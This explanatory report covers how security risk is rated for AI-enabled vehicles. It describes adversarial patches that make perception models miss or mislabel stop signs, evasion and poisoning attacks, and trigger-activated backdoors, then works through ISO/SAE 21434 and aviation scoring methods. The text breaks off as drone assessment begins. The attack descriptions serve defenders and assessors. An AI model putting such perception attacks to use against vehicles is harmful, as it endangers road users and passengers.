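# Security Risk Assessment for AI-Enabled Vehicles: How Attack Effectiveness and Likelihood Are Estimated for Cars, Aircraft and Drones

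## What a security risk rating of a vehicle contains

A security risk rating of a vehicle combines an estimate of the harm a deliberate attack could cause with an estimate of how easy or how likely that attack is. Manufacturers and authorities use such ratings to decide which weaknesses need fixing before a vehicle enters service. Rating vehicles has become harder as cars, aircraft and drones have come to rely on learned components, which are parts of the software trained on data. A typical example is the object detector, which picks out vehicles, people and signs in a camera image.

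Suppose someone sticks a printed patch on a stop sign. People still read the sign correctly, but the patch may cause the detector in an approaching automated car to report a speed limit sign, or no sign at all. Chakraborty and Chen (2024), in *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, use a patched stop sign to illustrate attacks that work through a vehicle's surroundings. An assessor who wants to rate the patch has several questions to answer:

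- Does the patch make the detector err?
- Does the car then do something dangerous?
- How hard is the patch to make and put up?
- Would anyone do it?
- How bad is the result?

Laboratory tests can measure how often the detector errs. Finding out how the car responds to those errors requires testing a whole vehicle or a good simulation of one. No engineering test can show whether anyone has a motive to attack.

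### The system and the attack

Engineers call a vehicle of this kind a cyber-physical system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines such systems in its *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) as "engineered interacting networks of physical and computational components". *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a perception model that is harmless on its own can be hazardous once it controls the brakes and steering, because the machine's motion can amplify an error before anything corrects it.

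An adversarial attack deliberately changes what a learned component senses, or the data it is trained on, to make it err. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) distinguishes evasion attacks, which alter the inputs of a finished model, from poisoning attacks, which interfere with training. The patch is an evasion attack. It is also a physical attack, since the attacker alters something outside the car and never touches its computers. Poisoning is rarer in the research on vehicles. Its most worrying form is the backdoor, which leaves a model performing well until a particular trigger appears, so ordinary accuracy tests are likely to miss it.

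Chakraborty and Chen sort attackers' goals into hiding, creation and misclassification. Hiding keeps the detector from reporting a real object, such as a stop sign. Creation makes it report an object that is not there. For example, a flat poster of a person can register as a pedestrian and make a car stop abruptly. Misclassification makes the detector give an object the wrong label, such as reporting a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The goal affects the rating because it affects the danger. A hidden stop sign threatens cross traffic, while a false pedestrian mainly threatens anyone following close behind.

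Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target model fully, including its structure and training data. A black-box attacker knows it only from outside, perhaps by observing its outputs, and grey-box attacks fall in between. In *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) expect the models in commercial vehicles to be proprietary, and so black-box to an attacker unless the design leaks. They still want independent auditors to have white-box access to study the worst case. An assessor who reads a high success rate from a white-box experiment should therefore ask how much of that success an attacker could achieve without full knowledge of the model. Such an attacker can often achieve some of it because, as NIST describes, an attack developed on one model may also work on another.

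### From sensor to steering

A chain of software lies between the patch and a collision. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers, describes an architecture that self-driving cars, ground robots and drones largely share. Sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply raw data. Perception turns the data into a list of objects, and localisation works out where the vehicle is. In cars, tracking then links detections of the same object across successive camera frames, and prediction estimates where each object will go. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns the plan into steering, braking or rotor commands.

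Drones depend heavily on inertial sensors to stay stable, and their low-level controllers may run 400 times a second. Cars need to know which lane they are in, so they rely on detailed maps and on sensor fusion, the merging of data from several sensors. According to Fernández Llorca and colleagues, learned components are prominent in perception, localisation and planning, and somewhat less so in control.

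An error has to pass through this whole chain to do harm. Zhang and colleagues note that a successful attack on one component does not guarantee system-level harm. Assessors therefore separate a component-level effect, an error in one model's output, from a vehicle-level effect, a change in what the whole vehicle does. In the stop-sign case, the patch may defeat the detector, but the planner may still brake if the car's map lists a stop sign at that junction.

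The later stages can also strengthen an attack. Zhang and colleagues rate an attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames as having only moderate continuity, but allow for tracking to raise that rating, since a tracker bridges the gaps between frames. This helps an attacker who wants a false vehicle to persist, but could hinder one trying to hide a sign that the tracker has already registered from further away. Prediction can also strengthen an attack by extending the path of a false vehicle at medium range until it appears to conflict with the car's own path.

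There is less evidence about the full chain than about its parts. Fernández Llorca and colleagues grade research on four levels: a weakness shown on a task unrelated to driving, one shown on a driving-related task, one shown on a test vehicle, and an exploit on the road. Most of the attacks they tabulate reach only the second level. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026) reviews 48 studies and identifies fusion as the least examined target, although fusion is meant to strengthen perception. Zhang and colleagues leave out end-to-end driving, in which a single network turns sensor data into driving commands. Such a system gives an assessor fewer intermediate outputs to inspect, and Fernández Llorca and colleagues already described end-to-end learning as becoming predominant in planning.

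### What "risk" means

The most widely used definition of risk is older than any of these systems. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, start from three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each possible course of events *i* gets a scenario *s*, a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk *R* is the complete list:

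*R* = {(*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*)}, *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

Even one patch on one sign produces several entries. The car may brake late and stop past the line, run through an empty junction, or hit a crossing vehicle. Kaplan and Garrick object to the common shorthand for risk as probability *times* consequence, and prefer "probability *and* consequence". In an invented example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,000 injuries and a 100% chance of one injury both multiply out to one, yet few people would treat them as the same problem. Any method that reduces a rating to one score loses some of this information.

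They also distinguish risk from hazard, which is a source of danger regardless of how likely it is to cause harm. A laboratory demonstration that a patch defeats a detector establishes a hazard, but assessing the risk also requires an estimate of how likely the attack is.

*Cyber Risk Assessment for Cyber-Physical Systems* (AlHarmali, Ali and colleagues, 2024) applies the same three questions to cyberattacks and defines cyber risk as the likelihood that an attacker exploits a weakness, together with the resulting impact. Chakraborty and Chen, by contrast, define "daily-life risk" as the likelihood that someone will use a given attack in real life. That definition leaves out consequences, so an attack can rank high on their list and still do little damage. Anyone comparing two published "risk" scores needs to check which definition each one uses.

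### Why an attack differs from a failure

Safety engineering traditionally deals with random faults and unintended hazards, while security engineering deals with deliberate acts. In a vehicle, both can lead to the same result. Feng and colleagues give the example of a lidar error that either a hostile laser pulse or a chance reflection could trigger. The methods for rating safety and security risks still assess different things, as *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) shows by applying both to the same perception system.

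The safety procedure rates severity, exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault matters) and controllability (whether a driver could still prevent the harm). Pavlitska and colleagues assign errors caused by crafted inputs the worst controllability class because a highly automated car has no driver to fall back on. The security procedure, a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), rates impact and feasibility. Their example is a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network report an empty road. They rate the impact high because the sticker could cause a crash, and the feasibility medium because the attacker has to get physically close. The resulting risk is high, but the security rating does not estimate how many people would try the attack.

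That estimate is left out because counting past events breaks down as a method with a reasoning adversary, as Brown and Cox (2011) explain in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Engineers can often learn how frequently a part fails by counting failures over many hours of use, because the part does not respond to being counted.

One difficulty is that attackers can choose when to act. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who acts only when the chance of success reaches some threshold. A patient attacker sets the threshold high, waits longer and succeeds more often, so the probability of success depends partly on the attacker's patience as well as on the target. An attacker targeting a vehicle could wait for favorable light or weather. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), severe sun glare combined with an altered stop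 sign left the perception system unable to give reliable output, and small changes in the sun's height had a large effect. A success rate averaged over all weather and daylight would understate the chance of a successful attack on a car if the attacker chooses the time.

Attackers also do research before they choose. Brown and Cox illustrate this with hypothetical figures for two attack plans. Both sides initially believe that plan A has a 30% chance of succeeding and plan B a 60% chance. If the attacker can learn nothing more, they choose B, and the probability that they choose A is zero. If they can find out in advance whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that it won't and that they turn to A. If they can find out whether each plan will work, and prefer A whenever it does, the probability that they choose A is 30%. The defender has the same knowledge in all three cases, but the probability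 changes with the attacker's access to information, which the defender may not know.

Defences and even published rankings can also change which attack an attacker chooses. An attacker who assumes that defenders have prepared for the top-ranked attacks may pick one from the middle of the list, so the ranking can make its own predictions wrong. Brown and Cox made this argument about terrorism, and it applies best to determined, calculating attackers, since a casual attacker is unlikely to study a risk assessment. They advise defenders to model what the attacker might learn and to choose defences that work across a range of attack probabilities, rather than to give up on estimation.

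Unlike mechanical failures, attacks can also be copied. Designing an adversarial patch that works may take expertise and many trials, while reproducing a known design may take little of either. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) reports that smart card certification rates the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. ISO/SAE 21434, the road-vehicle standard that contains the TARA, does not make this distinction. A vehicle's feasibility rating can therefore become outdated as soon as someone publishes an attack method, even if the vehicle has not changed.

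Finally, attackers often choose methods that take little effort. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, in which the attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring instead of the optimisation methods common in the research literature. Web fraud is very different from road traffic, but the finding suggests that the most sophisticated attack is not necessarily the most likely.

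### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Much of the confusion in this field comes from reading one measurement as if it were another. Four quantities need to stay apart.

| Quantity | What it describes | Usual form | For the stop-sign patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | How often the attack has its intended effect once someone tries it | Percentage of attempts, or of camera frames | How often the detector misses or mislabels the sign |
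| Attack feasibility | How easy the attack is to carry out | Rating from very low to high | The skill, time, equipment and access needed |
| Likelihood of use | How probable it is that someone will attempt it in a given period | Probability, or expected attempts per year | Whether anyone will put up such a patch this year |
| Impact | How bad the harm is if the attack succeeds | Rating from negligible to severe | Injuries and damage at the junction |

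Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency, which is the result of repeated trials, from probability, which they use to mean a degree of belief. An attack success rate is a frequency that a laboratory can measure. Likelihood of use may also appear as a percentage, but it is nearly always a degree of belief, because there are hardly any known attacks on the road to count.

Researchers have achieved high success rates with laser attacks on vehicle sensors, but the equipment can cost about $10,000, is hard to carry and is visible to everyone on the street. Chakraborty and Chen therefore judge such attacks less likely to occur in practice, however effective they are.

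An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a laser rig makes a detector err in 95% of attempts and a crude patch does so in only 20%. In one imaginary city, someone tries the rig once every ten years, while people put up 50 patches a year. The expected number of detector errors per year is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate:

- laser rig: 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, or roughly one error in ten and a half years
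- crude patch: 50 × 0.20 = 10 errors a year

The patch has a far lower success rate than the rig but causes about a hundred times as many errors. If nobody ever tried the rig, it would cause no errors, despite its 95% success rate. If one detector error in 50 leads the car to do something dangerous, the patch causes one dangerous event every five years and the rig about one every 500 years.

Feasibility enters this calculation only indirectly, through the number of attempts. People try easy attacks more readily than hard ones, but feasibility alone does not determine how many attempts they make. Sticking a patch on a sign may be easy but still rare if nobody gains by it, and a well-funded group with a strong enough reason may attempt an attack that requires expensive equipment.

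## How road vehicles are rated under ISO/SAE 21434

In a TARA under ISO/SAE 21434, car manufacturers combine two of these quantities, impact and attack feasibility, into a risk value from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). The standard lets manufacturers choose their own rating scales, and for the patched stop sign that choice can change the risk value from 2 to 5.

### What UN Regulation 155 requires

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) published ISO/SAE 21434 in August 2021. According to iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*, the standard applies to the electrical and electronic systems of series-production road vehicles whose development or modification began after publication, and it does not require any specific technology. Companies follow it voluntarily.

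The legal obligation comes from UN Regulation No. 155 (R155). R155 binds more than 55 countries, according to *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards* by Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci. In the European Union, it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to first registrations since July 2024.

R155 requires two levels of certification, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*. The manufacturer needs a certificate for its cyber security management system, the processes by which it handles security risks over a vehicle's whole life. Each vehicle type then needs its own approval, which requires technical tests showing that the manufacturer developed the vehicle under a certified system and that the vehicle can detect and respond to attacks. Approval also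 requires a risk assessment of the vehicle, as *Automotive Hardware Attacks* notes. An annex to the regulation lists threats the assessment must consider, such as debugging ports left over from development and the extraction of cryptographic keys.

R155 requires a risk assessment but does not explain how to carry one out. ISO/SAE 21434 provides a sequence of steps and a common vocabulary, and manufacturers use the resulting TARA to support their case for certification. However, *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) points out that the standard does not define exactly what the rating levels mean. The standard's points, thresholds and risk matrix appear in annexes as examples, and manufacturers may replace them.

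### The steps of a TARA

Analysts begin by defining the item, the component or group of components that carries out a vehicle function. The standard's worked example is a headlamp system. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this example. A control unit sends on and off commands to the lamps over the car's internal network, and a camera reports approaching cars so the system can switch from high beam to low beam.

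| Step | Lamps switched off | High beam blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Asset and property | Lamp command; integrity | Data on approaching cars; availability |
| Damage scenario | Car hits a tree at night at medium speed | Lamps stay on low beam at night |
| Threat scenario | Attacker sends a false "off" command | Attacker floods the network with messages |
| Impact rating | Severe (safety) | Moderate (operational) |
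| Start of the attack path | Navigation unit, over Bluetooth | Driver's phone and a Bluetooth adapter in the diagnostic port |
| Attack feasibility | Medium | Low |
| Risk value | 4 | 2 |

An asset is anything of value in the item, such as a component or a signal. Analysts decide which of its properties need protection. Confidentiality means that unauthorized people cannot get the data, integrity means that the data is complete and unaltered, and availability means that data or functions are accessible when the vehicle needs them. A damage scenario describes what happens to road users when an asset loses one of these properties, and a threat scenario describes what could cause the loss. A threat scenario can lead to several damage scenarios, and several threat scenarios can lead to the same damage scenario.

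Analysts rate the impact of each damage scenario separately for four categories of harm (safety, financial, operational and privacy) as negligible, moderate, major or severe. The safety ratings derive from ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for functional safety. The sophistication of the attack does not affect the impact rating, so an elaborate laboratory technique aimed at an unimportant asset still has a low impact.

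Next, analysts look for attack paths, the sequences of actions that would lead to a threat scenario. They can start from the attacker's goal and break it into smaller steps, usually by drawing an attack tree, or start from known weaknesses and work upwards. Yang and colleagues report that analysts still do most of this work by hand. When they compared human experts with software that generates attack trees using large language models, the experts tended to overlook unconventional attacks. An analyst who starts from the car's ports and radio links could easily miss an attack that uses a sticker on a road sign.

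Each path then gets a feasibility rating of very low, low, medium or high. If several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard's example uses the highest rating, since an attacker can take the easiest route. Methods differ on how to rate a path with several necessary steps. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues, 2023) adds up the effort that each step demands. The older method of the European research project EVITA, which Abouelnaga and Jakobs summarise, gives the whole path the rating of its hardest step. The difference matters for a path of several fairly easy steps, which only the first method treats as harder than any one of them.

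The impact and feasibility ratings together determine the risk value. Manufacturers can then avoid the risk by removing its source, reduce it with countermeasures, share it through contracts or insurance, or retain it. According to Kayashima, Kawaguchi and colleagues, a decision to reduce a risk leads to a cybersecurity goal, which the design must meet. A decision to share or retain it leads to a cybersecurity claim, which records the reasons. Costantino and colleagues criticise the standard for setting no thresholds for this choice. One company may redesign a component at a risk value of 3, while another accepts the same value and records its reasons.

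### Three ways to rate feasibility

The standard's Annex G gives three example methods for rating feasibility. They can disagree sharply about attacks that require someone to be physically present.

#### Attack potential

This method measures the effort an attack demands. Analysts score five factors and add up the points, so a higher total means lower feasibility. Unger and colleagues and *Automotive Hardware Attacks* reproduce the same example values:

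| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day 0; up to 1 week 1; up to 1 month 4; up to 6 months 17; longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

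A total of 0–13 points means high feasibility, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, and 25 or more very low.

Elapsed time includes the time needed to find the weakness and to develop and apply the attack. The window of opportunity describes what access an attacker needs and for how long. Equipment is specialised if an attacker can obtain it without much trouble, and bespoke if someone has to make it specially.

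The largest increase in the table is from 4 to 17 points, when the work takes more than a month. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* shows the effect on an attack that disturbs a chip electromagnetically while the chip checks a software update. The attack scores 27 points for the first person to develop it, who needs months, so its feasibility is very low. It scores 11 points for someone who repeats the published procedure on the same chip in their own vehicle, which makes its feasibility high.

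Not all published ratings use these numbers. EVITA gives 10 points for up to six months' work, while the standard's example gives 17. Costantino and colleagues score each factor from 1 to 4, and their example attack, which stops a car's electric windows from working, gets 13 points, or low feasibility on their scale. The same judgements (up to six months, proficient, confidential knowledge, moderate window, specialised equipment) add up to 35 points using the table above, well into the very low band.

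#### CVSS exploitability

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a scheme for rating weaknesses in information technology. The standard's example uses only the part of it that describes how easily an attacker can exploit a weakness:

*E* = 8.22 × *V* × *C* × *P* × *U*

*V* stands for the attack vector, meaning where the attacker has to be. Its value runs from 0.20 for physical access to 0.85 for access over a network. *C* stands for attack complexity (0.44 to 0.77), *P* for the privileges the attacker needs on the system (0.27 to 0.85), and *U* for whether a user has to do something (0.62 to 0.85). Higher values always mean an easier attack. Bergler (2023) gives the bands that convert the result into a rating:

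- high: 2.96–3.89
- medium: 2.00–2.95
- low: 1.06–1.99
- very low: 0.12–1.05

The attack vector affects the rating more than any other factor. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* calculates that an attack requiring physical access can score at most 0.91, even if it is simple and needs neither privileges nor a user's help. The maximum is 2.52 with local access to the system and 2.84 from an adjacent network, such as a Bluetooth connection. A physical attack therefore always rates very low, and only an attack over a wider network can rate high.

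Some analysts use more of CVSS than the standard's example does. *ACTISM* (2024), an experience report on automotive threat modelling, uses the full score, including the terms for impact and exploit maturity, as its feasibility rating. One of its threats requires physical access but scores 5.6 out of 10, which is rated medium. The exploitability formula gives the same threat 0.67, which is rated very low. Because the full score already includes impact, combining it with a separate impact rating in a TARA counts the harm twice.

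#### Attack vector alone

The simplest method involves no calculation and rates an attack only by where the attacker has to be. A network attack rates high, an adjacent one medium, a local one low and a physical one very low. The method suits early design, when analysts know a component's connections but little about how anyone might attack it. Its drawback is that every physical attack gets the same rating, whether it takes a minute or a year to prepare.

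### From two ratings to one risk value

The standard's Annex H contains an example matrix, which both Unger and colleagues and Marques and colleagues reproduce:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Annex H also gives a formula, *R* = 1 + *I* × *F*, where *I* and *F* are numerical values for the impact and feasibility ratings. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, ud din and Ahmed (2026) report that severe impact gives a risk value of 5 with high feasibility and 3 with low feasibility, so *I* × *F* must be 4 and 2 respectively. Negligible impact with high feasibility gives a risk value of 1, so the product is 0.

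Suppose that both sets of ratings run 0, 1, 1.5 and 2 from lowest to highest, which fits those results. For severe impact and medium feasibility, the formula and the matrix both give 4 (1 + 2 × 1.5). For severe impact and very low feasibility, the matrix gives 2 but the formula gives 1 (1 + 2 × 0). On this scale the formula can also produce fractions, such as 2.5 for moderate impact and medium feasibility, which a manufacturer would have to round to get a whole-number risk value.

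### Rating the stop-sign patch

A TARA of the patched stop sign could take the car's sign recognition as the item, the detector's output as the asset and integrity as the property at stake. In the damage scenario, the car enters a junction without stopping and hits a crossing vehicle. Suppose the analysts rate this as severe. In the attack path, the attacker designs a patch, prints it and puts it on the sign.

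The following attack-potential points are illustrative. Designing the patch takes an expert (6) up to a month (4) and requires confidential knowledge of the detector (7). The sign stands in a public place, so the window of opportunity is easy (1), and an ordinary printer counts as standard equipment (0). The total is 18, so feasibility is medium. If the expert can design the patch with public knowledge alone, for example on a freely available model, the total falls to 11 and feasibility becomes high.

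Suppose the analysts use CVSS and class the attack as physical and highly complex, requiring no privileges or user action. The score is 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.52, which is rated very low. Rating by attack vector alone gives the same rating.

These are the resulting risk values, all taken from the matrix:

| Method and assumption | Score | Feasibility | Risk if impact is severe | Risk if impact is major |
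|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack potential, confidential knowledge | 18 | Medium | 4 | 3 |
| Attack potential, public knowledge | 11 | High | 5 | 4 |
| CVSS, physical access | 0.52 | Very low | 2 | 1 |
| Attack vector alone, physical access | – | Very low | 2 | 1 |

The patch, the car and the junction are the same in every row. With severe impact, the risk value ranges from 2 to 5, or would range from 1 to 5 under the illustrative version of the formula. A manufacturer could reasonably accept a risk of 2 but would find a risk of 5 hard to leave untreated.

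Calling the attack "physical" is a judgement, because CVSS uses the term for attackers who have to touch or handle the vulnerable component, and this attacker touches the sign but never the car. "Adjacent" fits no better, because the patch does not travel over a network. If the analysts chose "adjacent" anyway, the CVSS score would be 1.62 (low) with high complexity and 2.84 (medium) with low complexity. Pavlitska and colleagues rated their sticker attack medium because it also requires proximity, so the same requirement can support either a medium or a very low rating.

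Rating remote attacks as more feasible makes some sense, since an attacker who can work from anywhere can reach more vehicles. The patch is an exception because the attacker has to place it on the sign only once, and it can then affect every susceptible car that passes.

Ratings under the attack-potential method also depend on the analyst's assumptions. An analyst might read the window of opportunity as the chance of catching one particular car at that junction and call it difficult, which adds 9 points. The total then becomes 27 (very low) with confidential knowledge and 20 (low) with public knowledge. Depending on what the analyst assumes about knowledge and the window of opportunity, the same attack can receive any of the four feasibility ratings, and each choice is defensible.

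Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge can also have a large effect on ratings in practice. ud din and Ahmed compared two versions of an attack that sends false position data to a lane-keeping system. One version used confidential design data and the other used only recorded network traffic. Both pushed a simulated car about 1.25 metres off its intended position, more than the 0.9 metres needed to leave the lane. The version with design data scored 21 points (low feasibility), and the version without it scored 8 (high feasibility). With severe impact, the matrix gives them risk values of 3 and 5 respectively. The knowledge factor accounted for only 7 points of the 13-point difference, and the other 6 came from the lower expertise and shorter time that the simpler version required. The drop from 18 to 11 points in the stop-sign example may therefore understate how much easier an attack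 becomes when the attacker does not need inside information.

Copying a published patch takes no expertise and less than a day's work. With an easy window of opportunity, the total is 1 point (again illustrative). Feasibility is still rated high, as it was for the patch that took an expert a month and scored 11 points, so the risk value is the same.

The rule of taking the easiest path complicates the rating further, because an attacker could simply cover or remove the sign. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* proposes that a path cannot add to the risk if another path causes the same damage and demands no more on any of the five factors. By that test, the patch does not change the risk value, because covering the sign already makes feasibility high. This holds only if both attacks have the same consequences, and they may not. Other drivers and road crews are likely to notice a missing stop sign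 sooner than a small sticker, so the patch could stay in place longer, a difference that none of the five factors measures.

### What the standard leaves open for learned components

ISO/SAE 21434 does not directly mention autonomous vehicles, according to Costantino and colleagues, although its general procedure can cover them. Analysts who apply it to a learned component must decide several matters themselves.

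One difficulty is identifying what the attacker has compromised. In the headlamp example, a false command replaces a true one, which is clearly a loss of integrity. With the patch, the camera accurately captures a real sign, and nobody alters the data on its way to the detector. If the analysts list only the camera signal as an asset, they may find no threat scenario, because the signal's integrity is intact. They have to list the detector's output as a separate asset and count a wrong output as a loss of integrity, even when the software runs as its developers built it.

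A related problem is that the sign falls outside the item's boundary, since it belongs to a road authority and not to the car manufacturer. Costantino and colleagues list the lack of a matching security standard for road infrastructure among the limits of ISO/SAE 21434, because weaknesses outside the vehicle can undermine an otherwise secure vehicle. A manufacturer cannot protect every stop sign, but it can make the detector more robust or have the car check the signs it detects against a map.

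The scales also don't measure how reliably an attack works. A patch that nearly always fools the detector can receive the same attack-potential points as one that rarely does. An analyst could count the extra attempts as elapsed time, as *Automotive Hardware Attacks* does for hardware faults that only sometimes succeed. That works when the attacker can keep trying, but it suits a patch on a sign less well, because the patch has only one brief chance to fool each passing car. The scales don't include the chance that a wrong detection leads to a crash either, and the impact rating assumes the crash has already happened.

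Experts disagree about the existing factors even for conventional attacks. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* cites industry practitioners who found that attack-potential ratings were inconsistent and that analysts interpreted the window of opportunity very differently. It also cites Schröder and Breier, who studied machine-learning models in automated driving and concluded that no single value can express an attacker's effort.

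A low rating can also reduce testing. The standard describes four cybersecurity assurance levels, CAL1 to CAL4, which set how rigorous the security work on a component should be. In its example, the level depends on impact and attack vector. A physical attack gets CAL2 if the impact is severe and CAL1 if it is major or moderate. If analysts class the patch as physical, that choice therefore gives it both a low feasibility rating and a low assurance level, which makes tests that could show the rating to be wrong less likely.

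*Automotive Hardware Attacks* suggests a remedy for hardware that could also work for learned components. It treats a low feasibility rating as a claim that the component resists attack, and accepts that claim only with evidence. It also rates the required knowledge as public unless there is evidence that the attacker needs information the manufacturer controls. The stop-sign patch would then start at 11 points rather than 18. The manufacturer could add the 7 points for confidential knowledge only after tests showed that patches developed on other models fail against its detector.

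Newer documents do not appear to fill the gap. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, so a manufacturer would still need a scale for an attacker's effort. ISO/SAE PAS 8475, which was still being published in October 2026, is more relevant. It develops the assurance levels further and introduces a "targeted attack feasibility", the rating that an attack should have once the manufacturer has added its protections. A manufacturer could use this to require that a sign patch rate no higher than low, but analysts would still need an agreed way of rating the patch to check whether the car meets the target. *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, from October 2026, and ud din and Ahmed's paper, from November 2026, both still use the original 2021 edition of ISO/SAE 21434 and its example scales.

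## How aircraft and drones are rated for approval

Aviation has two official routes for rating attacks, and neither produces a risk value like a TARA's. The manufacturer of a certified aircraft must show that every remaining security risk is acceptable. The operator of a medium-risk drone determines an assurance level from the people and aircraft nearby, and that level sets the security requirements. Both routes can lead to approval without an estimate of how often attacks will happen.

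### Certified aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs in the EU. According to its *Regulations & Standards* (2022), EASA changed its certification specifications in 2020 to require protection against "intentional unauthorised electronic interactions" (IUEI) that could make an aircraft unsafe. IUEI is aviation's term for a cyberattack.

EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) describes one accepted way to meet the requirement, and manufacturers may use another if EASA agrees. The central procedure is the product information security risk assessment. As an invented example, suppose an aircraft uses a camera and a learned component to find the runway when landing, and someone paints a pattern on the ground to mislead it. If the rules cover painted patterns, which is uncertain, the manufacturer would go through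 these steps:

1. Describe the security environment, including assumptions about outside organisations. One assumption might be that airports keep intruders away from runways.
2. Identify the assets, here the runway detector and its output.
3. Identify the attack paths, such as the route from the pattern through the camera to the autopilot.
4. Assess the safety consequences. The aircraft might line up with the wrong strip of ground.
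5. Evaluate the level of threat, taking existing protections into account. A second navigation aid that disagrees with the camera would lower it.
6. Decide whether the combination of severity and difficulty of attacking is acceptable.
7. If it is not, add protections, check that they work, and return to step 6.

The severity classes come from ordinary aviation safety rules, which rank the effects of a failure from minor through major and hazardous to catastrophic. AMC 20-42 itself contains no points scale and no matrix for step 6, and refers manufacturers to an industry standard for methods. The following matrix is illustrative and shows only how such a decision could work:

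| Severity of the effect | Easy to attack | Moderately difficult | Very difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Major | Unacceptable | Depends on the aircraft class | Acceptable |
| Hazardous | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
| Catastrophic | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Only with further protection |

Assessments of aircraft and drones use the difficulty of an attack in the same way that assessments of cars use attack feasibility, and neither measure includes how often anyone attempts the attack.

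The "depends" cell reflects an example in AMC 20-42. A threat with a major safety effect may be unacceptable for an aircraft certified under CS-25, the specification for large aeroplanes, depending on the level of threat and the scenario. The same risk may be acceptable under CS-29, which covers large rotorcraft. An "acceptable" rating for a helicopter's camera system therefore does not carry over to an airliner with the same camera. EASA says only that acceptability depends on the context and the product's certification criteria. A plausible reason for the difference is that large aeroplanes carry more people and must generally meet stricter safety criteria.

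Manufacturers also have to test the protections they rely on. EASA expects analysis, robustness testing, inspections and reviews, and, where necessary, tests from an attacker's point of view. The assessment continues after certification because the manufacturer has to consider threats it did not foresee. A newly published attack on runway detectors could reopen the assessment even if nobody had used it against an aircraft.

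### The standards behind the assessment

EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and its US counterpart, RTCA, publish the same detailed standards under their own numbers. ED-202A (DO-326A in the United States) sets out what a manufacturer has to do, and ED-203A (DO-356A) provides methods for doing it.

EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024), numbered ED-202B, replaced ED-202A and improved the guidance on analysing the effects of design changes. ED-203A has no matching replacement. EUROCAE's *ED-202B DO-326B Airworthiness Security* listed a draft change to ED-203A as due in September 2025, but in July 2026 EUROCAE was still publishing clarifications of the existing edition. Those clarifications, *Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards* (2026), answer industry questions but do not change what counts as compliance.

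EASA's guidance, AMC 20-42, recognises ED-202A, the older edition of the process standard, according to *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published* (Papageorgiou, 2026). A manufacturer that prefers ED-202B would presumably need to agree its use with EASA as an alternative means of compliance.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets security requirements through special conditions for individual designs. In August 2024, it proposed a general rule, *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection*, which would make many of those conditions unnecessary. According to Chemical Facility Security News (2026), the FAA had not sent a final version to the White House for approval by June 2026.

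### How SORA rates a drone operation

European rules divide drone flights into three categories. Low-risk flights in the "open" category need no authorisation, and the riskiest fall into the "certified" category, which works much like ordinary aircraft certification. The "specific" category covers flights in between, for which the operator has to assess the risk and apply for permission. Operators usually do this assessment with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by a group of aviation authorities called JARUS.

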